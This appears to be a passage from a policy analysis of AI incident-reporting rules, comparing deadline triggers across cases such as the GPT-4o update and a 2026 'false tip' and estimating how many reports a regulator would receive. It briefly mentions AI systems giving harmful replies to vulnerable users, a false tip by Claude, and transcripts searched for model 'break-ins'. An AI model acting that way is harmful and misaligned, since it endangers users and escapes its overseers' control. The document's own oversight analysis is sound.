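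| Case | Company noticed | Report due | Should have noticed | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 April 2025 | 2 May | 24 April | 1 May |
| Grok | 8 July 2025 | 15 July | 7 July | 14 July |
| Gemini | 21 February 2024 | 28 February | about 1 February | about 8 February |
| Data exposure | 20 March 2023 | 27 March | 20 March | 27 March |
| False tip | 28 September 2026 | 5 October | 18 July | 24 July |

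The change gains one day each for GPT-4o and Grok, nearly three weeks for Gemini, and 73 days for the false tip. The Gemini dates are plausible because users began noticing problems soon after the launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic eventually found the false tip in its own test logs, so the evidence had been there all summer.

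The stricter wording therefore matters most for failures that outsiders cannot see, which are also those companies are slowest to disclose. It makes no difference to the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI had detected the account and the mistake came afterwards. It also does not extend the duty to the Gemini images, because their harm would still be too slight.

The phrase "should have detected" has a drawback, though. A regulator looking back at the GPT-4o release would be tempted to treat the expert testers' unease as the moment when OpenAI should have known. Other companies might then stop their testers from writing down vague doubts. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small share of its users. One user in a thousand would have been 500,000 people, so if enough of them received dangerous replies, the deadline could have passed before the release.

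A better rule would require companies to search their records on a fixed schedule, and would start the deadline no later than the date a competent search would have found the problem. With weekly searches of its test logs, Anthropic should have found the tip by 25 July, and a report would have been due on 31 July. That is a week later than under the stricter wording, but Anthropic would have known in advance what it had to do.

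Searching on this scale is feasible. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for break-ins, software first picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found only the four known cases. But the search was not designed to find false tips, so it could have missed them.

### How many reports to expect

Anthropic's figures also show why a duty should not apply to everything that software flags. Reporting at the first stage would have meant 9.2 million reports, and reporting confirmed cases would have meant four. Those were internal transcripts, and most of the 9.2 million merely contained something like a web address, so the ratio does not carry over to public chatbots. A rough estimate for a national regulator has to rest on assumptions:

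- 200 million people in the country use chatbots each week.
- In any week, 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT.
- The chatbot replies badly to 5% of these people. This figure is invented, because companies do not publish the real one.
- Bad replies about medication, delusions and violence are as common as bad replies about suicide, which doubles the total.

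The number of bad replies a year is then:

200,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.05 × 52 × 2 = 1,560,000

A broad threshold that required a report on every incident and near miss would produce about that many reports. For comparison, the FDA receives more than two million reports a year about all medical devices.

The narrow threshold is the one in the draft, which has companies report individual cases only for deaths and serious injuries. Dividing by 300, the upper estimate of near misses per harmful event that Wei and Heim cite, gives 5,200 deaths and serious injuries a year. If companies learn of one in ten, they file 520 reports under part one. If they also report 40 widespread faults under part two, the total is 560.

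| | Narrow threshold | Broad threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 560 | 1,560,000 |
| Time to read and follow up each one | 8 hours | 15 minutes |
| Total hours | 4,480 | 390,000 |
| Full-time readers needed, at 1,600 hours a year each | 3 | 244 |

An agency with ten readers could review the reports filed under the narrow threshold in less than a third of their time. Under the broad threshold, it could read only about 4% of the reports and would probably miss most of those involving deaths.

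The narrow figure could easily be off by several times. If there are 100 near misses for each serious injury instead of 300, companies would file about 1,600 reports and the agency would need eight readers. Reports of coincidences would add more. The most important assumption is that companies learn of only one case in ten. If regular searches and better questions from doctors revealed all 5,200 cases, the agency would need 26 readers. So a duty that made companies look harder for injuries could overwhelm an agency whose budget assumed they would not. With only ten readers, the agency could still examine every death and widespread fault in full and read a random sample of the injuries.
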